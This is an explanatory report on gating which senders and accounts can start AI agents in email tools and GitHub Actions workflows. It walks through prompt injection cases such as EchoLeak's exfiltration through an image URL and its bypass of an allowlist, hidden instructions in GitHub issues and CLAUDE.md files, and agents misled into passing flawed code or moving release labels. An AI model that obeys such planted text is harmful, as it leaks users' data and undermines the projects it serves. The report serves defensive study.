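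But a list of customers is a much weaker safeguard than a list of employees. Each customer may see only their own records, while the agent can open everyone's, so each customer on the list gains possible access to every other customer's records. An attacker could sign up as a customer or take over one customer's mailbox. At a company with 5,000 customers, one stolen mailbox password would give an attacker possible access to the records of the other 4,999.

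Limiting who this agent could email would probably have protected it better. Its job only required writing to the company's own representatives. If software had blocked email to anyone else, the agent could still have routed requests, but it couldn't have emailed the records to the outsider. A hostile email could still have led it to send a representative something misleading, but that is a much smaller problem than leaking the customer database.

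### EchoLeak: the email that only waits

Limiting recipients would not have helped against EchoLeak, because the assistant involved couldn't send email on its own. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Office apps such as Outlook and Teams. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who couldn't use an organization's Copilot because only authenticated members had access. But the attacker could email an employee, and Copilot could read that employee's mail and files.

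The email did nothing when it arrived. It was worded as an ordinary business request to the employee, which got it past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, such as where a project stood, Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the hostile email too. The model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the details outside the company.

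Microsoft had two more defenses that should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The app also refused to load images from sites that weren't on an approved list. Aim's researchers got around the list by using a Microsoft Teams service that was on it and would fetch any web address on request. Hijacking a supplier's mailbox gets past a sender allowlist in much the same way. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most.

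Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee did have to use Copilot, which started the run. Copilot's gate worked as Microsoft intended, since the attacker never started a run. A stricter gate would have stopped the attack only if it had also kept out the employees the company bought Copilot for.

A sender check could have helped later, when Copilot chose what to retrieve. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. They also acknowledge that Copilot may then ignore relevant information. For an employee who works mainly with outside clients, the excluded messages could make up most of the inbox.

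Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The same work describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with instructions hidden from view led the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers could have missed it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

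Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, attributes EchoLeak to a combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Zenity's agent had the same combination. A sender allowlist would have removed that agent's exposure, because the model could read an outsider's email only if the email started a run. In EchoLeak, the exposure came from a search that an employee was authorized to request.

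### Checking the action instead of the sender

Microsoft also offers a control for Copilot Studio that checks an agent's actions before it takes them. In January 2026 Microsoft illustrated it with a finance agent at a fictional company. Every email to the company's invoice mailbox starts the agent, which enters payment details in a database and sends a confirmation to the sender. The agent also has a finance policy file for answering questions. Because it has to reply to outsiders, the company can't restrict its outgoing email to employees.

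In the example, an outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge for unrelated sensitive information and email the results to the outsider. The model adds both steps to its plan. Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends the proposed search, the results of earlier steps and context from the email that started the run to Microsoft's security software, Defender. Defender blocks the search, so the agent has nothing sensitive to send. Administrators can see the blocked step in a log, and the security team gets an alert.

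This check comes after the email has misled the model, and it doesn't depend on who sent the email. It could therefore catch hidden instructions from a supplier's hijacked mailbox or in a thread that Ana forwarded, both of which would pass a sender check. It could also work when a timer or a user starts the run. In another of Microsoft's examples, a malicious insider plants instructions in a shared document, and Defender blocks the email that would have sent a confidential file outside the company.

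These examples illustrate a product, and Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks Defender misses or how much legitimate work it blocks. Defender's decision also depends on judging the purpose of an action, which is harder than comparing an address with a list. An invoice mailbox is a good place to use both Defender and an address list. A company knows its regular suppliers, so it can let their addresses start the agent and have an employee handle the rest. Defender would then have to catch only the attacks that come through those suppliers.

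Some fraud would get past both. Suppose a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends a normal-looking invoice with a new bank account number. The email contains no hidden instructions, the address is on the allowlist, and entering payment details is part of the agent's job. To catch this, the company would have to phone the supplier on a number it already had, a precaution recommended long before agents existed.

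### Assistants that watch a personal inbox

A personal inbox gets useful mail from strangers as well as from people the owner knows. ChatGPT lets users choose whether every new Gmail message starts a task or only messages from certain senders do. On its Enterprise plan, an administrator must first allow event-triggered tasks.

In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a reporter let email from any sender trigger ChatGPT so that it could judge each message by its contents. The reporter asked it to flag emails that needed a response or came from family, and to draft replies. That afternoon it flagged three emails, one from the reporter's bank, one from a relative, and one about a change to an event the reporter had tickets for. Afterward the reporter found only two others that might have been worth seeing sooner, neither of them urgent.

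All three alerts seem to have involved people or businesses the reporter already dealt with, so an allowlist could have let them through. But the reporter would have had to think of adding the ticket seller beforehand, and people forget to expect messages like that. The trial shows why someone would want an open trigger, but not whether one is safe, because nobody attacked the inbox.

The reporter also told ChatGPT not to reply without approval, but having the software hold each reply for approval is safer than relying on the model to follow that instruction. In ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, a task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, in which case it pauses until the user reviews the action. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for hidden text to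 mislead the model.

An open trigger lets strangers disrupt an agent's work even if the model never leaks anything. OpenAI limits a user's event-triggered tasks to a combined 30 runs an hour. A burst of junk mail might use up that allowance, although ChatGPT sometimes groups several events into one run. An email that leads the model to attempt an action needing approval could also pause the task, perhaps leaving later messages unhandled until the owner notices. A sender filter would prevent most of this.

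OpenAI's dots are harder to fit into the three designs. A dot is an assistant in ChatGPT that, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, keeps working between conversations using the apps its owner connects. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2, 2026), OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". If a dot is already working when an email arrives, the sender hasn't meaningfully started it. The nearest design is probably the timer, since the owner sets a continuing goal and the dot looks at new material as it works. A sender allowlist that only controls who can start the agent would then block little.

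The protections OpenAI emphasizes for dots apply mainly to their actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that owners can set and a separate check before a dot acts. For example, a dot may notice that a store has cut the price of a recently bought television, but it needs the owner's approval to request a refund. According to OpenAI help pages quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), dots are designed to ask before making a payment or booking, and owners have to change passwords and transfer money themselves. OpenAI also warns that its defenses against prompt injection "do not eliminate" the risk.

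Owners are likely to look closely when a dot asks to spend money, but they may be less careful when it asks to open a web page. In ShadowLeak, a visit to a web page was enough to send private email data to an attacker. Dots have a setting that makes them ask before opening each new site, and OpenAI recommends against choosing "Always allow" instead. That is good advice for a dot that reads email, even though the requests will sometimes be annoying.

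## How do code repositories decide who can start an agent?

Code repositories mostly decide by the user's role in the project. The hosting site records which account caused each event and what that account is allowed to do, so the check doesn't have to rely on a sender address that could be forged, as it might in email. But like a customer-service inbox, a public repository is partly meant for strangers, who use it to report bugs and propose changes, so it is hard to limit who can start an agent.

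### From an event to a running agent

GitHub, a site that hosts many public repositories, has a continuous integration (CI) service called GitHub Actions. CI automatically builds, tests or manages a project when something happens in its repository, and maintainers now also use it to run agents.

Suppose a project on GitHub has an agent that answers bug reports, and a maintainer has added a workflow file set to run when someone opens an issue. When a user opens one, GitHub starts a temporary machine and runs the file's steps, one of which launches the agent. People can also start workflows by hand, and one workflow can start another (Gerst, 2026, *Attacking and Defending GitHub Actions*).

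GitHub gives every workflow run an access token, a temporary credential for the repository, and the workflow file can limit the token to read-only access. The run may also use secrets, credentials the maintainers have stored on GitHub, such as the key for a paid model or the password for publishing a release. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, counts a workflow as privileged if it can write to anything on GitHub, use secrets or produce something sensitive such as a release. Nearly every agent's workflow is privileged by this definition, because the agent usually needs a secret key to reach its model.

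Some runs have more authority than the maintainers may realize. In projects created before February 2023, a workflow that doesn't specify permissions gets a token with every write permission, unless someone has changed the default.

### Events that strangers can cause

On a typical public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or comment on one. They can also copy the repository to their own account (a "fork"), edit the copy, and propose the edits in a pull request. Any of these events can start a workflow, but GitHub gives some runs more authority than others.

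| What happens | Event name in the workflow file | Can a stranger cause it? | Can the run use secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opens an issue | `issues` | Yes | Yes |
| Someone comments on an issue or pull request | `issue_comment` | Yes | Yes |
| Someone opens a pull request from a fork | `pull_request` | Yes | No, and its token is read-only |
| Someone opens a pull request from a fork | `pull_request_target` | Yes | Yes |
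| Someone pushes code to the repository itself | `push` | No | Yes |

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* distinguishes two of these events, which have almost the same name and start at the same moment. With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed change. The stranger may have rewritten that file, so GitHub withholds the secrets. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the project's own copy of the file. None of the stranger's code runs unless the file's author sets that up, so GitHub gives the run access to secrets and a token with write access. GitHub built this event for chores such as labeling pull requests.

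Workflow authors often undo this protection by fetching the stranger's code and running it. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) gives the example of a workflow that runs a project's tests on the proposed version. The stranger can put any commands in the test script, which then run with access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

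Comments can be just as dangerous. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security at the Python Software Foundation, describe an April 2026 attack on the Python package elementary-data that involved no agent. One of the package's workflows pasted the text of comments into a shell command. An attacker wrote a comment that made the workflow run the attacker's commands, used the token to add a malicious file, and got the project's release system to publish it.

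GitHub's documentation treats a `pull_request_target` workflow as safe if it only inspects a stranger's code as data and never runs it. That test works for an ordinary program that counts changed lines, but it is a poor one for an agent because of prompt injection. An agent reviewing a pull request might follow instructions written in the code without running any of it.

With the safer event, `pull_request`, a run from a fork can't use secrets, so an agent whose model key is a secret can't reach its model. A maintainer who wants an agent to review outside contributions therefore has a reason to choose `pull_request_target`. Issue events have no safer version, so the maintainer of an agent that answers issues needs a gate or tight runtime limits.

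### A check inside the component

Most maintainers add a ready-made agent component to their workflow rather than write their own, and the component may restrict who can start the agent. Anthropic's claude-code-action and OpenAI's codex-action check whether the account that caused the event has write access, which is permission to change the repository's code. Most outside contributors lack it. If the check fails, the component stops before the model reads anything.

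*The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, from the cloud security company Wiz, compares the checks that several components make on who can start an agent. Many make none and leave the decision to whoever writes the workflow.

| Component | Who can start it by default | How a maintainer can loosen the check |
|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | Users with write access, but no bots | Admit users without write access, or admit some or all bots |
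| codex-action (OpenAI) | Users and bots with write access | Admit chosen accounts, all users or all bots |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Users with the admin, maintain or write role | Change the list of roles, or admit everyone |
| run-gemini-cli (Google), ai-inference (GitHub), claude-code-security-review (Anthropic) | Anyone who can cause the event | There is no check to loosen |

A maintainer can't reliably infer from the maker's name whether a component checks who is starting the agent, since Anthropic has one component that does and another that doesn't. If a project's agent starts on every comment and relies on claude-code-action to block outsiders, a maintainer who switches to run-gemini-cli to try a different model removes that check without editing a line about access.

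With the default check, OpenAI's sample workflow for reviewing pull requests would review only pull requests from people with write access. That is sensible for a private team, but on a public project it excludes most of the contributors whose code the maintainers know least about, so maintainers may be tempted to loosen the check.

Anthropic's *Security* page for claude-code-action calls admitting users without write access "a significant security risk". Anthropic recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as one that can only label issues. This is reasonable, since a stranger who takes over that agent can mislabel issues but can't change the code. Admitting bots also needs care, because anyone can create one, and Wiz found ways for outsiders to get past the checks in workflows that admit them.

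### Roles in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October 2026, generates a complete workflow file from instructions in plain English. The maintainer chooses the event and the model, and the software adds the access check. It also limits the running agent, which has read-only access by default, as InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes.

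According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, the generated workflow looks up the user's role when the run begins and cancels the run with a warning if the role isn't on the list of allowed roles. GitHub recommends removing the write role from the list for sensitive operations, which leaves only admins and maintainers. It labels the setting that lets anyone start the agent as high risk in public repositories. By default, pull requests from forks also can't start the agent, whatever the author's role.

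The role check applies to pushes, issues and pull requests, but not to timers. Skipping it for timers makes sense because outsiders can't set them. But strangers' text can still reach the model during a timed run, as it can with an email agent on a timer.

GitHub therefore has a separate filter for what the agent can read. In public repositories, the software that fetches GitHub content for the agent removes anything not written by an owner, member or collaborator. A maintainer who wants the agent to sort incoming bug reports has to turn this filter off, because strangers write most of those reports.

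Role checks also work less well when the request starts outside GitHub. A workflow can begin when someone creates a ticket in Jira, an app for tracking a team's work. Jira sends GitHub a request with an access token supplied by the project, and GitHub checks the token. If customers can create Jira tickets, a customer can start the agent even though GitHub has no record of the customer's account. The project would have to check the customer's identity in Jira before Jira sends the request.

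### A condition in the workflow file

Maintainers who use a component without a check can put one in the workflow file. This simplified workflow answers comments with an invented agent component:

```yaml
on:
  issue_comment:            # The trigger: anyone can comment
    types: [created]

permissions:
  contents: read            # A runtime limit: the token can't change code
  issues: write             # The agent can reply

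jobs:
  answer:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    # THE GATE: only members of the organization get past this line
    if: github.event.comment.author_association == 'MEMBER'
    steps:
      - uses: example/agent-component@v1
        with:
          model_key: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
```

When a stranger comments, the event matches this file, so GitHub checks the commenter's association with the project. The stranger isn't a member, so GitHub skips the job, no machine starts, and no model reads the comment. If a member writes the same comment, the job runs. Without the `if` line, both comments would start the agent with the same token and model key.

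The permissions in this file are runtime limits that apply no matter who starts the run. They would stop an agent misled by a stranger from changing the code, but not from posting something false or offensive under the project's name.

GitHub evaluates a condition like this before providing a machine for the job. A check inside a component runs on that machine, after any earlier steps. If one of those steps fetches and runs a stranger's code, that code runs before the component's check does.

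The condition is also less exact than a component that looks up the account's actual permission. A note in OpenWrt's workflow describes the owners, members and collaborators it admits as users with write access, but a member of an organization may have only read access to a particular repository. The condition would still admit that member, whom the lookup would reject. In a small project, the people admitted and the people with write access may be the same, but the difference could be large in a company with thousands of employees in its GitHub organization.

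Every workflow needs its own condition, so a maintainer who adds a second agent has to remember to gate that one too.

### Labels and other approvals

A label lets a project accept requests from strangers without letting them start the agent. Suppose a stranger opens an issue about a crash. A maintainer reads it, decides the agent should handle it, and adds a label such as "agent-fix", which starts the workflow. GitHub doesn't let ordinary outside users add labels, so the stranger can't start the workflow.

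This is an approval gate because the stranger's text reaches the model only after a person has had a chance to read it. A check for write access will usually admit the run, since the maintainer caused the event. The maintainer may still miss an instruction hidden in a long error log. Projects should also be careful about software that adds labels automatically. If an agent that sorts new issues can add the "agent-fix" label, a stranger may be able to get it to start the other agent.

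GitHub Agentic Workflows supports labels as triggers, although GitHub recommends them mainly to reduce clutter. A typed command makes GitHub examine every comment and record a skipped run for each one that doesn't contain the command. A label avoids this because people add labels much less often than they comment.

With the manual approval setting in GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers can also make a run wait until a named reviewer approves it on GitHub's website. This suits an agent that runs a few times a week, but on a busy project, reviewers might start approving runs without reading them.

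GitHub has also begun to automatically hold runs that look malicious in public repositories until someone with write access approves them while logged in to the website. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) describes the protection, which GitHub announced on July 28. It is aimed at attackers who use stolen credentials to add malicious workflow files. Such an attacker could pass a check for write access, but a stolen access token alone wouldn't let them approve the held run. GitHub hasn't disclosed how it identifies suspicious runs or how often it is wrong, so maintainers can't tell how much to rely on the protection.

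### A policy for the whole organization

People with write access can edit workflow files, including the gates in them. When someone pushes code, GitHub has traditionally run the workflow file contained in that push. Someone who steals a contributor's account could therefore push a version of the file, or a new workflow, without the gate.

In June 2026 GitHub introduced workflow execution protections, which control whether a workflow can run. An administrator sets rules for a repository, an organization or an enterprise, and GitHub checks them before any run begins. The rules are kept outside the repository's files, so editing a workflow file doesn't change them. The protections became generally available on September 17.

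The administrator can write actor rules and event rules. An actor rule lists the accounts or roles that may start workflows, and it can also cover software such as Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. An event rule lists which events may start them, so an organization could allow `push` and forbid `pull_request_target` everywhere. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that rules can also apply to a single workflow file. An organization could then let only maintainers start its agent while the project's ordinary tests still run for every contributor.

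A strict rule can easily block runs that a project needs. For example, an administrator who lets only maintainers start workflows may not know that a bot starts the weekly release. GitHub therefore has an evaluate mode, which reports every run that a rule would have blocked but doesn't block it. The administrator can watch the reports for a few weeks, allow the bot, and then enforce the rule. Smith notes that GitHub's documentation lists evaluate mode as a feature of its Enterprise Cloud plan, so smaller projects may have to test their rules by enforcing them.

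### Writing code without starting automation

An actor rule can stop a contributor with write access to a GitHub repository from starting its workflows. By default, anyone with write access has been able to start them since GitHub Actions launched. Before actor rules, a project that trusted someone to work on its code also had to trust them with automation that might hold the password for publishing releases.

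claude-code-action and codex-action treat write access as permission to start the agent. If 200 people have write access to a project, all 200 can start the agent, and so can anyone who steals one of their accounts. An actor rule that allows only five named maintainers to start it reduces the number of accounts a thief could use to five.

Actor rules also cover Copilot and other apps, so an organization could let a coding agent propose and edit code without letting it start the workflows that publish releases. An agent that followed a planted instruction could still write bad code, but it couldn't publish that code by starting the release workflow itself.

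The rule controls who starts a run, not whose code the run uses. If a maintainer unknowingly merges bad code from the agent, the maintainer's own account starts the next workflow, and the rule allows it. The project still needs someone to review the code carefully.

### GitHub's default block

GitHub has also used event rules to change the default for public repositories. In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), it announced that it would begin blocking `pull_request_target` in public but not private repositories on December 2, a month later than first planned. Projects that need the event can allow it generally or for particular workflow files. GitHub scheduled two trial blocks in November, each lasting two hours, to show maintainers what would break.

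The Python Software Foundation's experience suggests that closing these triggers takes some work even for security specialists. By mid-November Fiedler had set an event policy for the GitHub organization behind PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Larson was still changing the last few repositories in Python's own organization that used insecure triggers, and planned to turn on the policy there afterward. Organizations on GitHub's paid plans can set one policy for all their repositories, but those on the free plan have to set it separately for each repository.

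The default block covers only `pull_request_target`. An agent that starts on new issues or comments can still run with access to secrets at a stranger's request, unless its component, its workflow file or the organization's policy restricts who can start it.

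## How much do trigger gates prevent in practice?

No published study seems to count the attacks that trigger gates have stopped. Researchers have instead counted how many agent workflows on GitHub an outsider could exploit, and how many have a gate. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) has the most detailed count, covering 13,392 workflows that use AI components.

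### Tracing a stranger's text

The researchers wrote a program that reads workflow files without running them. It traces any text an outsider can write, such as an issue title, a comment or a branch name, through the file. The path is risky if the text enters an agent's prompt, because the agent could then misuse its tools. It is also risky if the text enters the prompt of any model whose answer a later script acts on, because an outsider who influences the answer may control the script.

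A workflow in OpenAI's repository for Codex had both problems. When someone opened an issue, the workflow put its title and body into a prompt that asked Codex to choose labels. A script then applied the labels Codex returned. An outsider could write an issue that misled Codex into misusing its tools or returning the wrong labels.

The program next checks whether a gate keeps outsiders from triggering the path. It counts gates built into the component and gates added by the workflow's author. It doesn't count a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions, because the attack targets the same model that has to follow that line. The program reported OpenAI's labeling workflow, which used codex-action, because the maintainers had set codex-action's gate to admit every user.

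| Workflows | Number |
|---|---|
| Use at least one of the AI components | 13,392 |
| Have a risky path | 881 |
| Have a risky path and a gate that blocks it | 362 |
| Have a risky path and no effective gate, according to the program | 519 |
| Are exploitable, according to the researchers' check of those 519 by hand | 496 |

Of the workflows that needed a trigger gate, 41.1% had one that looked effective. The researchers didn't test the gates with attacks, so this figure doesn't measure how many attacks the gates stop.

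In 429 of the 496 confirmed cases, the outsider's text came from the title or body of an issue, while only 50 involved the title or description of a pull request. GitHub's new default block on `pull_request_target` would therefore leave most of these workflows as exposed as before.

### Gates that come with the component

Most of the protection came from gates built into the component, which workflow authors didn't have to write. Of the 362 workflows, 306 were protected only by a built-in gate, 27 only by a gate the author added, and 29 by both.

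Very few components have a built-in gate. Of the 1,033 components that Wang and colleagues analyzed, 732 use a language model, and only 21 of those (less than 3%) can check who is calling them. Built-in gates still protect many workflows because claude-code-action, by far the most popular component, has one.

Subtracting the 335 workflows from the 881 leaves 546 with a risky path and no effective built-in gate. Workflow authors had added their own gate to 27 of those, or about 5%.

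When a component had a gate, most maintainers seem to have left it on. Only 27 confirmed cases involved claude-code-action or codex-action. Most of the 335 workflows with built-in protection probably used one of these two components, given their popularity. If so, the gate was still on in more than 90% of the risky workflows that used them.

This is good evidence for building gates into components and turning them on by default. Maintainers can easily overlook a missing gate, because the agent still works when they test it. A default gate protects maintainers who never think about strangers, and those who want to admit strangers have to change a setting.

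Workflow authors don't often write other protections either. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examined the instructions in 288 files written for GitHub Agentic Workflows and found that 9.4% addressed prompt injection. Because the role check is on by default, authors who never considered an attack could still get a gate.

### Comparing components with and without a gate

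Wang and colleagues report how many workflows use each popular component and how many cases were confirmed, but not the rate. The rates in the last column below were calculated by dividing confirmed cases by workflows.

| Component | Built-in gate? | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Cases per 100 workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 |
| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8 |
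| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8 |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7 |
| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4 |

The two Anthropic components provide the most informative comparison because they run the same agent. About one in 400 workflows using claude-code-action was exploitable, compared with one in 11 using claude-code-base-action, which has no gate. This large gap suggests that the gate makes a difference.

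But the gate may not explain the whole gap, because maintainers choose a component to suit a job. Someone who wants an assistant for their own team can use claude-code-action with its default settings. Someone who wants an agent to answer every new issue may prefer a component that strangers can trigger by default. That person's workflow would be more likely to have risky paths even if the two components were equally safe. A fairer comparison would count only workflows with a risky path, but the researchers don't break those down by component.

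codex-action shows how much the setting matters. It has a gate, yet its rate is more than ten times that of claude-code-action. The OpenAI labeling workflow is one reason a gated component can still appear among the confirmed cases, since its maintainers had opened the gate to everyone.

The rate for ai-inference is the least useful for judging gates. This component only sends a prompt to a model and returns the text, so it isn't an agent. Its cases arise because a later script uses that text without checking it. In addition, 93 of the 519 reported workflows are copies of an old GitHub template that summarizes new issues.

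That template put the model's summary inside single quotes in a shell command. If an outsider got the model to include a single quote in the summary, the shell could run the text after it as a command. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by handling the summary as data, and still let anyone trigger the workflow. Copies of the template kept the flaw, so many of the cases come from one mistake by its author, which called for safer handling of the summary rather than a gate.

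Google's official example for run-gemini-cli spread similarly, and more than 100 workflows adopted it or a close variant. The example sorts issues on a timer, so a check on the sender wouldn't have helped. The script that applied the labels didn't check whether the model's answer referred to one of the issues it had been asked to sort, so an outsider's issue could change the labels on a different one. Google fixed the example after the researchers reported the flaw.

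### Would the attacks work?

Reading a workflow file can show that an outsider's text reaches a model, but not whether the model will follow instructions in it. In *We cannot simulate AI security research*, a team that tests attacks on live workflows argues that most of the attacks reported by Wang and colleagues would probably fail. To succeed, an attacker has to start the workflow, get text in front of the model, get the model to follow it, and do real damage with the agent's access.

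The team also reports that most workflows don't start automatically for people who aren't collaborators, and that almost nobody changes this. This is compatible with the count, since the 496 confirmed cases are less than 4% of the workflows examined and could be the few that maintainers opened to outsiders. The objections about deceiving the model and doing damage are harder to answer by reading a workflow file.

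Maintainers' responses suggest that at least some of the findings were real problems. The researchers formally reported 85 previously unknown cases and had heard back about 26 by publication. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of those 26.

The method can also miss exploitable workflows. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only other scanning tools had raised and found 13 real cases. A larger gap is text that an agent fetches during its run. If the workflow gives the agent only an issue number and the agent looks up the issue, the stranger's words never pass through the workflow file. Wang and colleagues recommend this pattern, with tight limits on the commands the agent can use, but it can still expose the model to hostile text, as Copilot's own search did in EchoLeak.

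The count also doesn't show whether runtime limits would have been enough. Of the confirmed cases, 391 involved changes on GitHub such as labels and comments, 307 involved running commands or other tools, and some involved both. A workflow where an outsider can only cause a wrong label may not need a gate at all, but it counts the same as one where an outsider can run commands.

### Testing a gate against live attacks

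*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compared a gate with several runtime limits by running real workflows in temporary repositories. The experiment used nine attacks, all delivered through pull requests from outsiders, and five ordinary review tasks to check whether the agent remained useful. Each attack and task ran five times.

Some attacks put instructions in the pull request's description. Others added a file such as CLAUDE.md, which an agent loads as the project's own instructions. One such file contained an instruction to ignore comparisons in security code, and the reviewing agent then missed a flaw that it found when the file was absent.

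| Protection | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the GitHub token out of the downloaded repository | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including CLAUDE.md, before the review | 3 | 4 |
| All three limits | 2 | 4 |
| A gate that admits only trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All three limits and the gate | 0 | 3 |

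The gate did best, stopping all nine attacks, but the choice of attacks guaranteed that result. Every attack came from someone outside the trusted list, so the agent never started. The gate would not have stopped an attack through a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. The results for the limits are more informative because the agent did start and the limits had to contain it.

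Two attacks worked despite all three limits. In one, the description persuaded the agent to pass a flawed change. In the other, an extremely long pull request ran up the owner's bill for the model. A gate avoids this cost, which with Claude Opus 4.7 was $1.11 per pull request if the agent complied and $0.32 even if it refused.

Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, followed both instruction-file attacks designed for their workflows, while the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them. A project using a newer model might therefore gain less from a trigger gate, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model tested, still followed both attacks.

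The live tests also uncovered an accidental gate. In one attack, an outsider's failing test contained instructions for an agent that repairs code, and the agent moved a release label onto unreviewed code. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outside account, the repair job never ran, because it depended on information that GitHub leaves blank for pull requests from forks, so they dropped the attack from their results. A scanner that didn't account for this would have reported a serious vulnerability.

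### Later counts of gates

*GHAgentCI*, a November study (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), found gates in a much larger share of workflows. It examined 9,265 workflows with coding agents in active repositories, as of early October. Among those that start on issues or comments, 85% restrict who can trigger them.

Much of the difference between the two studies may come from what each counted, so it doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers have become more careful since May. The 41.1% figure covers only workflows with a risky path, whereas the 85% covers every workflow with those triggers. The later study also leaves out general AI tools, which probably include ai-inference. Removing the 393 confirmed ai-inference cases from the earlier figures raises the share with a gate to roughly three-quarters.

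Maintainers are also changing how they add agents. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, ready-made components fell from 73.9% to 42.1% of new agent workflows, so their defaults now affect a smaller share. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which checks roles automatically, grew from 0.4% to 26.6%. Workflows that run an agent directly from the command line grew from 7.3% to 27.6%. These bypass any gate built into a ready-made component, so maintainers have to write their own.

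Gates are less common in workflows that use `pull_request_target`, the trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests the most authority. Only 55% of the 327 workflows that use it restrict who can trigger them. GitHub's default block should now cover most of the remaining workflows, which number roughly 147.

Runtime limits were much rarer than gates in workflows that start on issues or comments. Only 19% of these workflows explicitly set the permissions of the agent's GitHub token. The others may still get a narrow token from the repository's default settings, but many maintainers appear to rely on the gate without choosing what the agent can do if someone gets past it. Ogenrwot and colleagues treat their data on restrictions as exploratory because their software infers the restrictions from the workflow files and doesn't test them.

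Logs of actual runs might eventually show how often gates block people. For *GH-AWTrace*, Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1.6 million log archives from GitHub Agentic Workflows, of which about 1.07 million were empty. They checked 2,900 of the empty archives, and 2,699 showed only skipped jobs. A job can be skipped because a gate blocked it or because a harmless comment didn't contain the agent's command, and the study doesn't separate the two.

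Of the archives that contained logs, 45% came from runs started by a timer, which a check on the sender can't protect, and about 15% came from runs started by issues or issue comments.

### Attacks on real projects

How much a gate prevents also depends on how often attacks happen. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions hidden from human readers but visible to an agent. It found 43 attacks, or about one for every 3.3 million items. It didn't count attacks in visible text, so the true number is probably higher.

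The attackers chose their targets carefully. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the targeted project ran, and 19 were in repositories belonging to large technology companies. In April 2026, an outsider opened an issue in OpenAI's Codex repository with hidden text disguised as new instructions for the labeling agent. The instructions were to contact an outside server and print some of the settings of the machine the agent was running on. This was almost exactly the attack that Wang and colleagues warned about in that repository.

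Accounts with no connection to the target project posted 29 of the 43 attacks. A check for write access would have kept all 29 from starting an agent. It would not have stopped another 11, which were issues that one person posted as bait in their own repositories. The issues contained instructions for any agent working on them to promote that person's projects. The agent's own user would normally send it to such an issue, so the gate would treat the request as authorized.

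Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by replaying all 43 against five models with simulated tools. Four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, never carried out the hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did so in eight cases, including the attack on OpenAI's labeling agent. The researchers ran each attack only once per model and used their own short prompts, so the results don't show what happened in the real projects.

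The results suggest that a gate adds the most protection when the agent runs on a cheap model. Maintainers are likely to choose a small, fast model for an agent that runs on every new issue, and seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort issues. Those agents are also among the hardest to put behind a gate.

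## How do trigger gates fail?

Researchers have published ways to bypass several gates that looked effective in the workflow file, including the one in claude-code-action. The known failures have five main causes.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a name | An outsider uses a name that the gate trusts | Checking a permanent account identifier and its actual permissions |
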